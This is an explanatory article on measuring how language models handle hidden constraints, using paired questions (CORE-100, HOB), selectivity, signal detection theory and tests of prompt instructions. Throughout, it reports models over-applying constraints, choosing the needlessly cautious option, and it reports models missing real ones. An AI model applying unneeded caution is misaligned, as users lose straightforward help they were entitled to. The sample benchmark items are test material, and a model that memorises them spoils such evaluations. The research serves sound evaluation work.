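Changing one word of the dog question helps to separate the two cases, as does changing "piano" to "guitar". If the user wants to "get my dog biscuits" instead of "get my dog washed", the dog can stay at home and the user should go straight from work.

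### Selectivity

In both versions of the question, going home first is the careful option. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the careful option when the constraint is present, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same option when the constraint is absent. The letters stand for Active and Removed, which is what Li and colleagues call the two versions in *The Model Says Walk*. They define selectivity as the difference:

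S = p_A − p_R

A model that ignores the constraint has a selectivity of 0, however cautious it is, and a perfect model has a selectivity of 1. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, contains the same information on a more familiar scale:

balanced accuracy = ½(p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S)/2

Accuracy on constraint-present questions alone is p_A. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives the amount by which the one-sided score overstates the paired one:

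p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½(p_R − (1 − p_A))

Here p_R is the rate of over-application and 1 − p_A is the rate of misses. The overstatement is therefore half the difference between the two error rates, and is negative for a model that misses constraints more often than it over-applies them.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the careful option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
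| Never chooses it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.805 | 0.11 |

The figures for GPT-5.4 come from CORE-100, a set of 100 paired questions by Li and colleagues. GPT-5.4 missed the constraint 8% of the time and over-applied it 31% of the time, so the overstatement is ½(0.31 − 0.08) = 0.115, or 0.111 using the unrounded rates.

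Selectivity doesn't show which kind of error a model makes, so a tester should report p_A and p_R as well. A model with rates of 0.69 and 0.08 would have the same selectivity as GPT-5.4, but if one question in ten had a hidden constraint, GPT-5.4 would be right 71% of the time at these rates and the other model 90% of the time. The real gap would probably be smaller, since most everyday questions don't resemble one with a hidden constraint as closely as the biscuit question does.

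### How Li and colleagues built CORE-100

Each of the 100 scenarios offers a careful option and a convenient one. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a person can carry a lamp, and so reverses the right answer. The goal, options and format stay the same. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by a quarter of a word on average and never by more than two words.

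Each scenario also has two longer versions in which the constraint still applies. One states the missing fact, that the couch is far too heavy to carry. The other adds an irrelevant clause of similar length in the same position (matched control text), such as a remark about the couch's light grey cover. Comparing the two separates the effect of the fact from the effect of adding a clause.

Li and colleagues drafted the texts with help from Claude but left the right answers to people. They started with 141 candidates and recruited 22 trained volunteers, 20 to rate the questions and two to audit the pairs. Five raters judged each version of each scenario, and within a round of rating nobody saw two versions of the same one. The raters could choose either option or answer "both", "depends" or "neither". A scenario had to meet all of these conditions:

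- At least four of the five raters agreed on the action, and at most one abstained.
- The raters' average confidence was at least 3.5 out of 5.
- Both auditors, who saw the two versions side by side, agreed that only the intended fact had changed.
- The raters' average score for how natural the text sounded was at least 3 out of 5.

Li and colleagues lowered the last threshold from 4 after seeing the ratings, because 4 would have excluded every scenario that met the other conditions. They logged the change and made it without looking at any model's answers, so it probably didn't favour a particular result. But raters found the constraint-absent versions less natural in all three rounds, with averages of 3.3 to 3.6 against 4.0 to 4.2 for the constraint-present versions. For example, people rarely ask whether they should drive to a car wash to buy a gift card. Some over-application may come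 from models treating an odd question as a slip or assuming that the user had a reason to ask it.

One hundred scenarios passed. Li and colleagues froze them in three waves and recorded a digital fingerprint of each wave before any model answered it, so that nobody could later drop questions that spoiled a result. Seventeen of the 100 had been in an earlier pilot, but leaving them out doesn't change the main finding.

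The models had to choose between two options, labelled A and B, whose order varied between scenarios. Each model answered every version seven times with an empty system prompt and its default reasoning settings. Software read the choice from the first line, which avoids having to judge free text. But a model limited to A or B can't give the sort of answer a user might find most helpful, such as "go straight there if the dog is with you at the office".

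### Results for ten models

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity (95% interval) | Rank by p_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 2= |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 (0.75–0.89) | 2= |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 (0.74–0.89) | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 (0.72–0.86) | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 (0.62–0.80) | 6 |
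| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 (0.58–0.72) | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.56–0.71) | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 (0.31–0.51) | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. Every model's accuracy on the questions with the constraint was therefore higher than its balanced accuracy. The gap ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.11 for GPT-5.4, and these gaps remain significant after correcting for testing ten models.

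Ranking the models by selectivity also changes their order. Claude Opus 4.6 got every constraint-present question right but ranks only fourth by selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. The intervals for the top five models overlap considerably, so their exact order is uncertain. It is much clearer that Llama 4 Scout is less selective than the rest, and that a model can get every constraint-present question right and still get 18% of the other half of the test wrong.

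Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, but the human figure is biased upward because the same ratings decided which questions to keep. For every question kept, at least four of five raters chose the expected action in each version, which guarantees p_A ≥ 0.8, p_R ≤ 0.2 and a selectivity of at least 0.6. The raters had also seen earlier drafts of 40 scenarios. A new group of people would probably score lower, and the intervals of the top four models already include the raters' 0.87, so the comparison doesn't show that these four are worse than people at such questions.

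The errors were consistent. Li and colleagues took each model's most common answer to each version and found just one pair in 1,000 where a model swapped the two correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 81 pairs correctly and chose the careful option for both versions of the other 19. GPT-OSS-120B over-applied the constraint in 19 pairs and missed it in 14.

Since models tend to repeat their answers, a tester with a limited budget should write more pairs rather than run each one more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all seven runs right on 89.8% of the question versions, and exactly five or six right on none. Extra runs would have added little to the first few, whereas about four times as many pairs would halve the width of the intervals.

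### The weakness on presence constraints

Li and colleagues sort the constraints into five families. Presence means that something, such as the car or the dog, has to be at the destination. The others are capability (the means can't do the job), validity (a precondition fails), scope (the business doesn't offer the service) and procedure (a step or a time window is missing).

| Family | Scenarios | p_A | p_R |
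|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 16 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Capability | 22 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Validity | 21 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Scope | 24 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Procedure | 17 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The models over-applied all five kinds of constraint at similar rates, but most of their misses were in the presence family. The gap was most striking for GPT-5.4, which got 47% of the constraint-present versions right in that family and 100% in each of the other four. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 100% on presence. There were only 16 presence scenarios, and Li and colleagues treat this breakdown as exploratory.

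Stating the missing fact helped the models that had room to improve. Across all the families, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on constraint-present questions rose from 80% to 97% with the fact, but only to 81% with the matched irrelevant clause. GPT-OSS-120B went from 87% to 98% with the fact and to 86% with the irrelevant clause. These models could generally use the fact when the prompt included it, and the extra words alone barely changed their accuracy.

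The control text needs as much care as the question. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used neutral sentences from a shared pool instead of clauses written for each scenario. On their questions, Llama 4 scored 79% with nothing added, 93% with the fact added and 63% with a neutral sentence added. They report the 29-point difference between the last two scores as the effect of the fact's content, but more than half of it comes from the neutral sentence lowering the model's score.

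### Changing the distance instead of the constraint

A tester can also keep the constraint and vary the cue. Li and colleagues did this with seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and as a control they asked about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances. Instead of sampling answers, they read off the models' probabilities and computed a score for each distance *d*:

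s(*d*) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. For coffee, the score should start high and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, the distance doesn't matter, because the car has to be there either way. If the constraint governed the decision, the car wash curve would be a flat line below zero. If the constraint were just one influence among several, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit lower by some constant δ:

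s_car wash(*d*) ≈ s_coffee(*d*) + δ

All seven models showed the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97. The average shift ranged from −2.0, which multiplies the odds of driving by about 7, to −10.1, which multiplies them by about 24,000. In six models, the preference for walking short distances still outweighed this shift, and they began to favour driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Questions about filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre gave similar curves.

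The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it wasn't reasoning differently from the others. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was just +0.9, so a modest average shift of −2.5 kept the car wash curve below zero. CORE-100 supports their reading, because the model got only 48% of the constraint-present versions right in the presence family.

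However, a sloping curve can be reasonable. Someone who knows that the car must come along has one reason to drive 50 metres and two reasons to drive 10 kilometres, so they could be surer of the second answer. The correlation also doesn't measure how steep the curves are, so a car wash curve that fell only from −5 to −6 could still match the shape of a steep coffee curve. The better evidence against the six models is that their curves cross zero, which means the distance alone changes their answer.

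The scores also measure only an immediate answer, so a model that at first favours "walk" might still correct itself in a written chain of thought.

### What the earlier benchmark could not show

Before CORE-100, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. Its 500 questions include 142 with a hidden constraint and 141 rewrites without one. Most of the rest vary the strength of the cue or how openly the question states the constraint. Fourteen models answered in free text, and another model, Qwen3-32B, graded their answers. The fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the constraint-present questions. Presence questions were again the hardest family, at 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other families.

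On the rewrites without the constraint, the average fell to 73.9%. The rewrites changed too much to establish that over-application caused the drop. When Li and colleagues audited 100 of the pairs, only four met the standard for a minimal edit that they later used for CORE-100, and the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average. For example, one question asks whether to carry a 500-pound gun safe upstairs or hire movers, while its rewrite asks for the quickest way to get a desk lamp upstairs and no longer lists the two options. The lower score could also reflect these other changes or errors by the grader.

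The paper's conclusions changed as its methods improved. An earlier version used the lower scores on the rewrites as evidence that many correct answers came from a conservative bias, but the current one bases that claim on CORE-100. The earlier version also counted a question as passed only if all ten runs were right. It found no consistent link between cue strength and error rate, and concluded that strong cues didn't simply overwhelm the models. The current version counts individual runs on 19 scenarios, each with three cue strengths, and accuracy rises from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one.

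Li and colleagues also reported at first that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal, which they measured by replacing each phrase with a contradictory one. With neutral replacements the ratio was between 1.2 and 19, so they no longer rely on its size. They also withdrew their early optimism about a prompt that breaks the goal into steps. Anyone citing the paper should check the version, because several findings changed under much the same title.

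*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* is also easy to confuse with this work. Its question set is called CORE100, but the questions come from HOB and Qwen3-32B graded the answers. On that set, Li, Krishnan and Padman classify GPT-5.4 as balanced, with errors on 18% of constraint-present and 21% of constraint-absent questions. On the validated pairs, GPT-5.4's error rates were 8% and 31%. Its selectivity is about 0.61 on both sets, so it tells the versions apart about equally well, but on the validated pairs its errors are mostly on constraint-absent questions. A model's tendency to over-apply constraints evidently depends on the questions and the grading as well as on the model.

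### Contamination and newer models

The car wash question is now a poor test, as Marina Danilevsky of IBM pointed out. In another set of answers from Opper AI, one model's argument for driving is partly that Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and other leading models get the puzzle right. The answer apparently drew on reports about the puzzle that were not very accurate, since GPT-5 failed three of Wunderlich's ten runs.

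Pairs give some protection against memorisation. A model that has merely memorised "drive to the car wash" will also recommend driving when the user only wants to buy a gift card there, which raises p_A and p_R together and leaves selectivity at 0. But once both versions are public, a model can memorise both answers. For HOB, Li and colleagues searched public collections of web text and found no exact copies of their main questions. Such a search can't detect reworded copies, and it becomes outdated once the benchmark is online. A tester who needs a trustworthy score should write new pairs and keep them private.

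The CORE-100 results apply to the models as they were in July 2026, and companies can change a model without changing its name. Some of the ten were already not the latest versions, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 in April. In Opper AI's published answers, GPT-5.5 still recommended walking to the car wash, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 recommended driving. These are single answers to a famous question, so they are very weak evidence about either model.

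SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of impossible requests, offers more evidence on newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, did so in only 14.4%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Unlike CORE-100, SaliTrap requires a model to object in its own words, and a model fails if it raises the problem but completes the task anyway. Wu and colleagues also selected requests that had made a strong reasoning model fail, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Since every request contains a trap, the scores also can't show whether the newer models are more selective or just more willing to object.

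### How to write a pair

1. Write down the constraint in one sentence, such as "The dog has to be at the pet shop." Most people should apply it without being told.
2. Add a cue that favours the wrong option and stays true in both versions. Here, it is that the shop is next to the office.
3. Describe the two options neutrally. "Go home first" is fine, but "go home first to fetch the dog" gives away the inference.
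4. Change one fact so that the constraint disappears and the convenient option becomes clearly better. "Washed" becomes "biscuits", and everything else stays the same.
5. To test a hint as well, write a clause that states the missing fact ("my dog is at home") and an irrelevant one of the same length ("my dog is quite old").
6. Show the versions to at least five people each, with nobody seeing both, and have someone else compare them side by side. Keep the pair only if nearly everyone chooses the expected option in each version.
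7. Fix the questions, the answers and the scoring rule before any model sees them. Vary the order of the options across pairs, and include several kinds of constraint.

A bad pair usually has one of the faults below. The watch battery and the bleach come from candidates that Li and colleagues rejected.

| Sign of a bad pair | Example | Why it is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint only probably applies | A jeweller's shop can't replace a watch battery | Many jewellers do replace them |
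| Informed people dispute the constraint | Household bleach can't chlorinate a swimming pool | It can, so the "wrong" answer may be right |
| Both options remain reasonable after the edit | The user wants a collar for the dog instead of a wash | Some people would bring the dog to try it on |
| The edit changes a second fact | The user wants biscuits, and the shop is about to close | The hurry could change the answer by itself |
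| The edited question sounds odd | The user asks whether to drive to a car wash for a gift card | The model may assume that the user left something out |

If nearly every model fails the same constraint-absent version, the question may be flawed, and the tester should show it to new raters. But the tester should not delete it just because the models failed, since removing questions that models fail would raise every score.

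## Testing instructions on both halves of each pair

A tester can use pairs to judge an instruction as well as a model. Suppose a user asks, "My son needs an eye test. The optician next to my office is quiet at lunchtime. Should I go then, or wait until he's out of school?" The user should wait, because the son has to be there. If the son only needs a glasses case, the user can go at lunchtime. An instruction that helps the model account for the constraint will make it recommend waiting more often only for the eye test, while one that merely makes the model cautious will make it recommend waiting more often in both cases.

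### Separating a hint's content from its length

A hint should be tested against matched control text. The tester might add "He's at school until four" to one copy of the eye test question and "He's turning eight in June" to another. If the model gets 60% right with nothing added, 65% with the birthday sentence and 75% with the school sentence, then adding a sentence accounts for 5 points of the gain and the hint's content accounts for the other 10.

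In Li and colleagues' comparison on CORE-100, the content of the hint raised the score by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and at most 7 for each of the other seven models. In 150 of the 200 prompts with an added clause, the clause mistakenly began with a lower-case letter after a full stop. Because the prompts were matched, this error was equally common with both kinds of clause and did not bias the comparison.

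Most of the models with small gains had little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, since it missed 6% without the fact and still missed 5% with it.

Li and colleagues added these clauses only to the constraint-present questions. A tester can also add "He's at school until four" to the question about the glasses case, where it is still true but doesn't affect the answer. If the model then recommends waiting, it is reacting to the mention of school, and some of its gain on the eye test may come from the same reaction.

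*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, the August 2026 paper by Li, Krishnan and Padman, extends the idea to a ladder of five levels, from no hint to one that nearly states the constraint. For the eye test, a ladder might look like this:

| Level | Added text |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | "Think about what the visit involves." |
| 2 | "Think about who needs to be there." |
| 3 | "The optician has to examine the patient." |
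| 4 | "The son has to be there, and he's at school at lunchtime." |

For each level above zero, the researchers subtract the model's accuracy with the best of three control texts from its accuracy with the hint. They look for the lowest level at which the difference exceeds 10 points. In their test of six models, accuracy rose with every level. The difference exceeded 10 points by level 2 for the models that tended to over-apply constraints, but only at level 3 for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.4.

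Testing a ladder of hints is more informative than testing one because it shows how specific a hint has to be before it works. But a fixed threshold of 10 points penalizes strong models, since a model that starts at 93% can't gain that much. The choice of control matters too. The ladder's controls changed accuracy by at most 4 points, whereas the neutral sentences in the paper's main experiment lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 10 points. Like the clauses in CORE-100, this ladder covers only constraint-present questions. "Think about who needs to be there" could easily make a model recommend waiting for the glasses case as well.

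### Four prompts on CORE-100

Li and colleagues tested four general instructions on both halves of all 100 pairs, putting each instruction before the question and running every question seven times on four models. The first three instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be achieved, and to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. The fourth was a counterfactual check, in which the model had to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable and check whether its answer would still work.

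An instruction can change the rate of careful answers when the constraint is present (p_A) and when it is absent (p_R). The change in selectivity is the difference between these two changes:

ΔS = Δp_A − Δp_R

| Model | Step by step | List conditions | Break down goal | Counterfactual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
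| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Before collecting the data, Li and colleagues planned 12 tests, one for each of the first three instructions on each model. If no instruction had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 46%. They therefore used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. The smallest was 0.0032, for breaking down the goal on DeepSeek R1, which becomes 0.038. The next was 0.0102, which becomes 0.11, so only the DeepSeek R1 result remained significant. It was a gain of 0.041 for a model that was already among the most selective.

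That gain came almost entirely from DeepSeek R1 missing fewer constraints. Its accuracy on constraint-present questions rose from 96.4% to 99.7%, close to the 100% it reached when the prompt included the missing fact. The same instruction made GPT-OSS-120B miss more constraints, lowering its accuracy on those questions by 5 points. This loss and GPT-5.4's loss from listing conditions would both have been significant without the correction. So the evidence that these instructions can hurt is about as strong as the evidence that they can help.

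The counterfactual check did by far the most harm, raising DeepSeek R1's over-application from 12% to 43% and cutting its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, while the model's accuracy on constraint-present questions hardly changed. In the glasses case, the check amounts to asking whether going at lunchtime would work if the optician were closed. It wouldn't, so the model may choose to wait even though the optician is open. Li and colleagues kept this instruction out of their planned tests because it builds in the contrast they were measuring. DeepSeek R1's result shows that this kind of check is not an upper bound on what prompting could achieve, although Li, Krishnan and Padman treat it as one.

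The experiment rules out large improvements for most of the models, but not for Claude Opus 4.6, where the 95% interval for listing conditions runs from −0.04 to +0.10. The answer format may also have weakened the instructions, because the models had to put their choice on the first line. A model that reasons privately before it answers can still list conditions in that reasoning, but any other model has to choose before it has written anything. This may partly explain why telling the models to think step by step changed no model's selectivity by more than 0.013. The experiment also tried only one wording of each kind of instruction, so a better wording might have a larger effect.

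### The same prompt on the earlier benchmark

Listing conditions looked like a good fix on HOB, the team's earlier and less carefully matched benchmark. The scores below are the percentage of questions a model got right in all ten runs. "All questions" includes variants that belong to neither half.

| Model | All questions | Constraint present | Constraint absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8 → 74.8 | 71.8 → 82.4 | 58.9 → 70.9 |
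| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2 → 57.8 | 66.9 → 57.0 | 28.4 → 58.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6 → 74.8 | 84.5 → 84.5 | 60.3 → 61.7 |

With the instruction, Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose by 6.6 points because a large gain on constraint-absent questions outweighed a loss on the questions the instruction was meant to help with. Someone who saw only the overall score would have recommended the instruction, even though it makes this model overlook more constraints.

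The instruction improved GPT-5.4's results on both halves of HOB, but on CORE-100 it left accuracy on constraint-present questions almost unchanged and raised over-application by 5 points. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to any one factor, because the benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring. Requiring ten correct answers in a row could by itself exaggerate a gain, because a model that is right 90% of the time on a question has a 35% chance of meeting that standard, while one that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance. A 5-point improvement per run can therefore look like a 25-point improvement.

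### Caution and discrimination

Selectivity identifies a model that ignores the constraint, but it can also change when a model only becomes more or less cautious. Signal detection theory separates caution from the ability to tell two cases apart. It assumes that each question gives the model some evidence that a constraint applies, and that the model takes the careful option whenever this evidence exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the amount of evidence follows a bell curve for each type of question, with a higher average when the constraint is present.

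The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the criterion c. If z converts a rate into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

d′ = z(p_A) − z(p_R)

c = −½(z(p_A) + z(p_R))

A higher d′ means the model tells the versions apart better, and a negative c means it leans towards the careful option. The table gives both values for GPT-5.4 with and without the instruction to list conditions, and for two imaginary models with the same sensitivity as GPT-5.4 but different thresholds.

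| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no instruction | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.90 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.4, listing conditions | 0.924 | 0.359 | 0.565 | 1.79 | −0.54 |
| Same d′, neutral threshold | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Same d′, very cautious | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.90 | −1.00 |

The instruction seems to have made GPT-5.4 slightly more cautious and slightly worse at telling the versions apart. If only its threshold had moved, its selectivity would have fallen to about 0.59 instead of 0.565, so caution explains a little under half of the loss. This distinction matters because, as with the two imaginary models, a threshold shift alone can change selectivity. Moving GPT-5.4's threshold to the neutral point would raise its selectivity by 0.05, more than any instruction achieved on CORE-100, without making it any better at recognising constraints.

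This calculation is only an illustration. It uses rates pooled over 100 questions, and since GPT-5.4 usually repeats its answer to a given question, the spread in the curves mostly reflects differences between questions. The change in d′ is small and could be due to chance. The method also fails at perfect scores, because z(1) is infinite. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all 700 runs on constraint-present questions. Testers usually fix this by adding half a success and half a failure, which gives a d′ of about 4.1 if they count 700 runs, but about 3.5 if they count 100 questions.

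Even so, the calculation can rule out explanations. For example, greater caution alone doesn't explain DeepSeek R1's result under the counterfactual check. With the check, the model took the careful option in 43% of cases where the constraint was absent, far more often than before. If only its caution had changed, its d′ would have stayed at 2.97 and it would have caught 99.7% of the real constraints. Instead it caught 96%, slightly fewer than before, and its d′ fell to about 1.94. The check evidently also made the model worse at telling whether the constraint was present.

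### An instruction that names the distinction

A more specific instruction can work better. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants can tell when to use what they remember about a user. In one of its 1,227 pairs, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market. The preference should decide the answer when the user can afford anything on offer, but not when they only have enough credit for the self-serve urn. The models chose from four replies, first with an ordinary instruction to use memories when relevant, then with a stricter one explaining that a preference can be true without applying to the situation.

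| Model | Used the preference when it applied | Used it when it didn't | Change in selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 → 67.6 | 11.5 → 3.6 | −0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 → 66.0 | 14.7 → 7.9 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 → 80.3 | 22.9 → 19.0 | +5.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6 → 67.6 | 20.3 → 11.0 | +5.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 → 69.6 | 57.4 → 39.0 | +12.9 |

Seven of the eight models used the preference less often even when it applied, which Lu and colleagues describe as a trade-off. But wrong uses usually fell more than right ones, so selectivity rose for six models. The instruction gave the models a lot of help, since it named the distinction being tested. Using preferences less often can raise selectivity by itself, but d′ rose for all eight models, so they also seem to have become better at telling when a preference applied.

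Selectivity and d′ can disagree. For Claude Opus 5, selectivity fell by about a point while d′ rose from 1.92 to 2.26, because d′ gives more weight to a fall from 11.5% to 3.6% than to one from 76.4% to 67.6%. Whether that weighting is right depends on the shape of the curves, which nobody has checked here. A company that knows roughly how often each situation occurs and what each mistake costs is better off calculating the expected cost directly than using d′.

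A reminder doesn't have to increase unnecessary caution either. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), models had to decide whether to act on a user's preferences or to intervene. Emphasising that they could intervene led to slightly fewer needless interventions in all three models tested, and Claude also missed fewer necessary ones.

### Why two papers disagree

Li, Krishnan and Padman report large losses in accuracy from the same four kinds of instruction. They ran ten models on 100 questions taken from HOB in May 2026. Accuracy on constraint-present questions rose by only 1 to 4 points on average, while accuracy on constraint-absent ones fell by 47 points with step-by-step reasoning and by about 44 with the other instructions. The table compares the effect of listing conditions on the four models that both papers tested. A positive number means more errors on constraint-absent questions.

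| Model | CORE-100 | August paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.013 | +0.544 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.049 | +0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.027 | +0.351 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.036 | +0.534 |

CORE-100 suggests that instructing a model to list conditions is mostly useless and slightly hurts some models. But in the August paper, the same kind of instruction lowers GPT-5.4's accuracy on constraint-absent questions from 79% to about 35%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

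Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute the harm to models mentioning the hidden requirement more often, because a model that mentions it tends to act on it whether or not it applies. The requirement came up in 30% to 50% of answers without an instruction and in 84% to 96% with one. They support their explanation by noting that at least 91% of the correct answers mentioned the requirement. But when nearly all answers mention it, nearly all correct answers will too, even if mentioning it makes no difference. Their software also counted a mention whenever an answer shared two content words with a description of the requirement, so an answer that rejected the requirement, such as "your son doesn't have to be there for a glasses case", could count.

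The paper's results for thinking mode are even more extreme. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on constraint-absent questions fell from 60% to 4% or less when it could think before answering. The figure reported for the largest thinking budget is −2%, which is impossible for an accuracy. It equals the accuracy on constraint-present questions minus the reported difference between the halves, so at least one of those two numbers must be wrong.

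DeepSeek R1's results give a stronger reason for doubt. The model always reasons before answering and has no budget setting, so the choice of budget had no effect on it. Yet its accuracy on constraint-absent questions fell from 76% in the main experiment to between 17% and 20%. Chance can't explain such a large drop over 100 questions with four runs each, so something other than thinking must have changed between the experiments, such as the prompt, how the answers were processed or the grading.

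The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap. Without an instruction, GPT-5.4 got 78% of HOB's constraint-absent questions right and 79% of the August paper's, which come from the same pool. With the instruction to list conditions, it got 100 of HOB's 141 constraint-absent questions right in all ten runs. Even if the August paper's 100 questions had included all 41 others, GPT-5.4 should have scored at least 59% there, not 35%. This assumes that the questions and the wording of the instruction changed little between the experiments. The answer format can't explain the gap either, since models answered HOB in free text too.

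That suggests the grading may be at fault. Li and colleagues tested how much a grader's instructions matter by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100, 120 from each of the four versions of the questions. Software had already read the choice in each answer, so the correct grades were known. When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 correctly. When they added a description of the constraint, taken from the constraint-present version, GPT-5.4 still graded the 360 constraint-present answers correctly, but it failed 95 of the 96 correct answers to constraint-absent questions. It also failed the 24 incorrect ones, so a model would have scored about 1% on the constraint-absent questions whatever it answered.

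This is close to Claude Opus 4.6's scores in thinking mode. A grader with the wrong description could therefore produce apparent harm as large as the August paper reports. That paper used Qwen3-32B as its grader and doesn't specify what the grader was told about the constraint-absent questions. When Qwen3-32B graded HOB, it received a note that the constraint had been removed. Even then, two people who graded a sample of those answers agreed with it only 75% and 87% of the time, compared with 89% to 97% on the other questions.

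This explanation is incomplete, though. The same grader scored models between 50% and 87% on constraint-absent questions without the added instructions, so it can't have marked nearly every answer wrong in that experiment. Either the grader received different information in the two experiments, or it was more easily misled by answers that discussed the constraint. Both are possible, and the added instructions did make models mention the constraint far more often, but nobody has shown that either happened. The test with the misleading description also used a different grader and answers in a fixed format.

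Regrading a few hundred of DeepSeek R1's answers, either by people or with a neutral rubric, would probably settle the question, and Li, Krishnan and Padman promise to release all their raw answers. Until someone does this, CORE-100 is the better guide to the size of the harm, because people validated its pairs and software read the answers. But it doesn't show that the instructions are harmless in ordinary conversation, where a model has to write its own advice. Claude Opus 5's selectivity in PairPref was 64.9 points when it chose from four replies and 1.5 when it wrote its own. For the market coffee, it correctly picked the cheap drip coffee from the list, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and walk to another shop.

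### Sound requests as a control

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, September 2026) tests whether models notice flawed requests for recommendations. In one pair, a user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting. In the sound version, the user asks for a weight limit of at least 500 pounds, which settles the choice. In the flawed version, the user says only that the bench must support their weight and their plates, without giving the total, so a good answer would ask for it.

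Eleven models answered 400 such pairs. They objected to 49.45% of the flawed requests and to only 0.55% of the sound ones, or 24 out of 4,400. Almost every time a model caught a flaw, it also accepted the sound version of the same request. Their main error is therefore missing problems, not objecting too readily. Models on CORE-100 over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so an instruction to check might help more on these pairs than it would there.

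Chen and colleagues didn't test a checking instruction. Premise Critique Bench, the set of flawed mathematics problems, tested one, but never with sound problems. Neither experiment shows how such an instruction affects false alarms.

Among the seven models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 27% of the flaws that a model noticed in its reasoning never appeared in its answer. This rose to 73% for requests that left out necessary information, such as the one about the weight bench. Telling a model to mention any problem it notices could bring out many of these flaws without making it search harder for problems. But the sound requests in RPCBench may be easier to accept than real ones, because two language models wrote them to be fully answerable. Real users write vaguer requests, so an instruction to object could cause more false alarms in practice than on the benchmark.

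Signal detection theory gives a rough forecast of the effect of caution alone. The rates in RPCBench correspond to a d′ of about 2.5 and a very high threshold for objecting. If an instruction only lowered that threshold until the models caught 75% of flawed requests, they would also object to about 3% of sound ones. In every 1,000 requests, if 50 were flawed, the models would catch 13 more flaws and raise about 25 more false alarms. An instruction that caught as many flaws with clearly fewer false alarms would be doing more than making the models more likely to object.

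## Looking for the constraint inside the model

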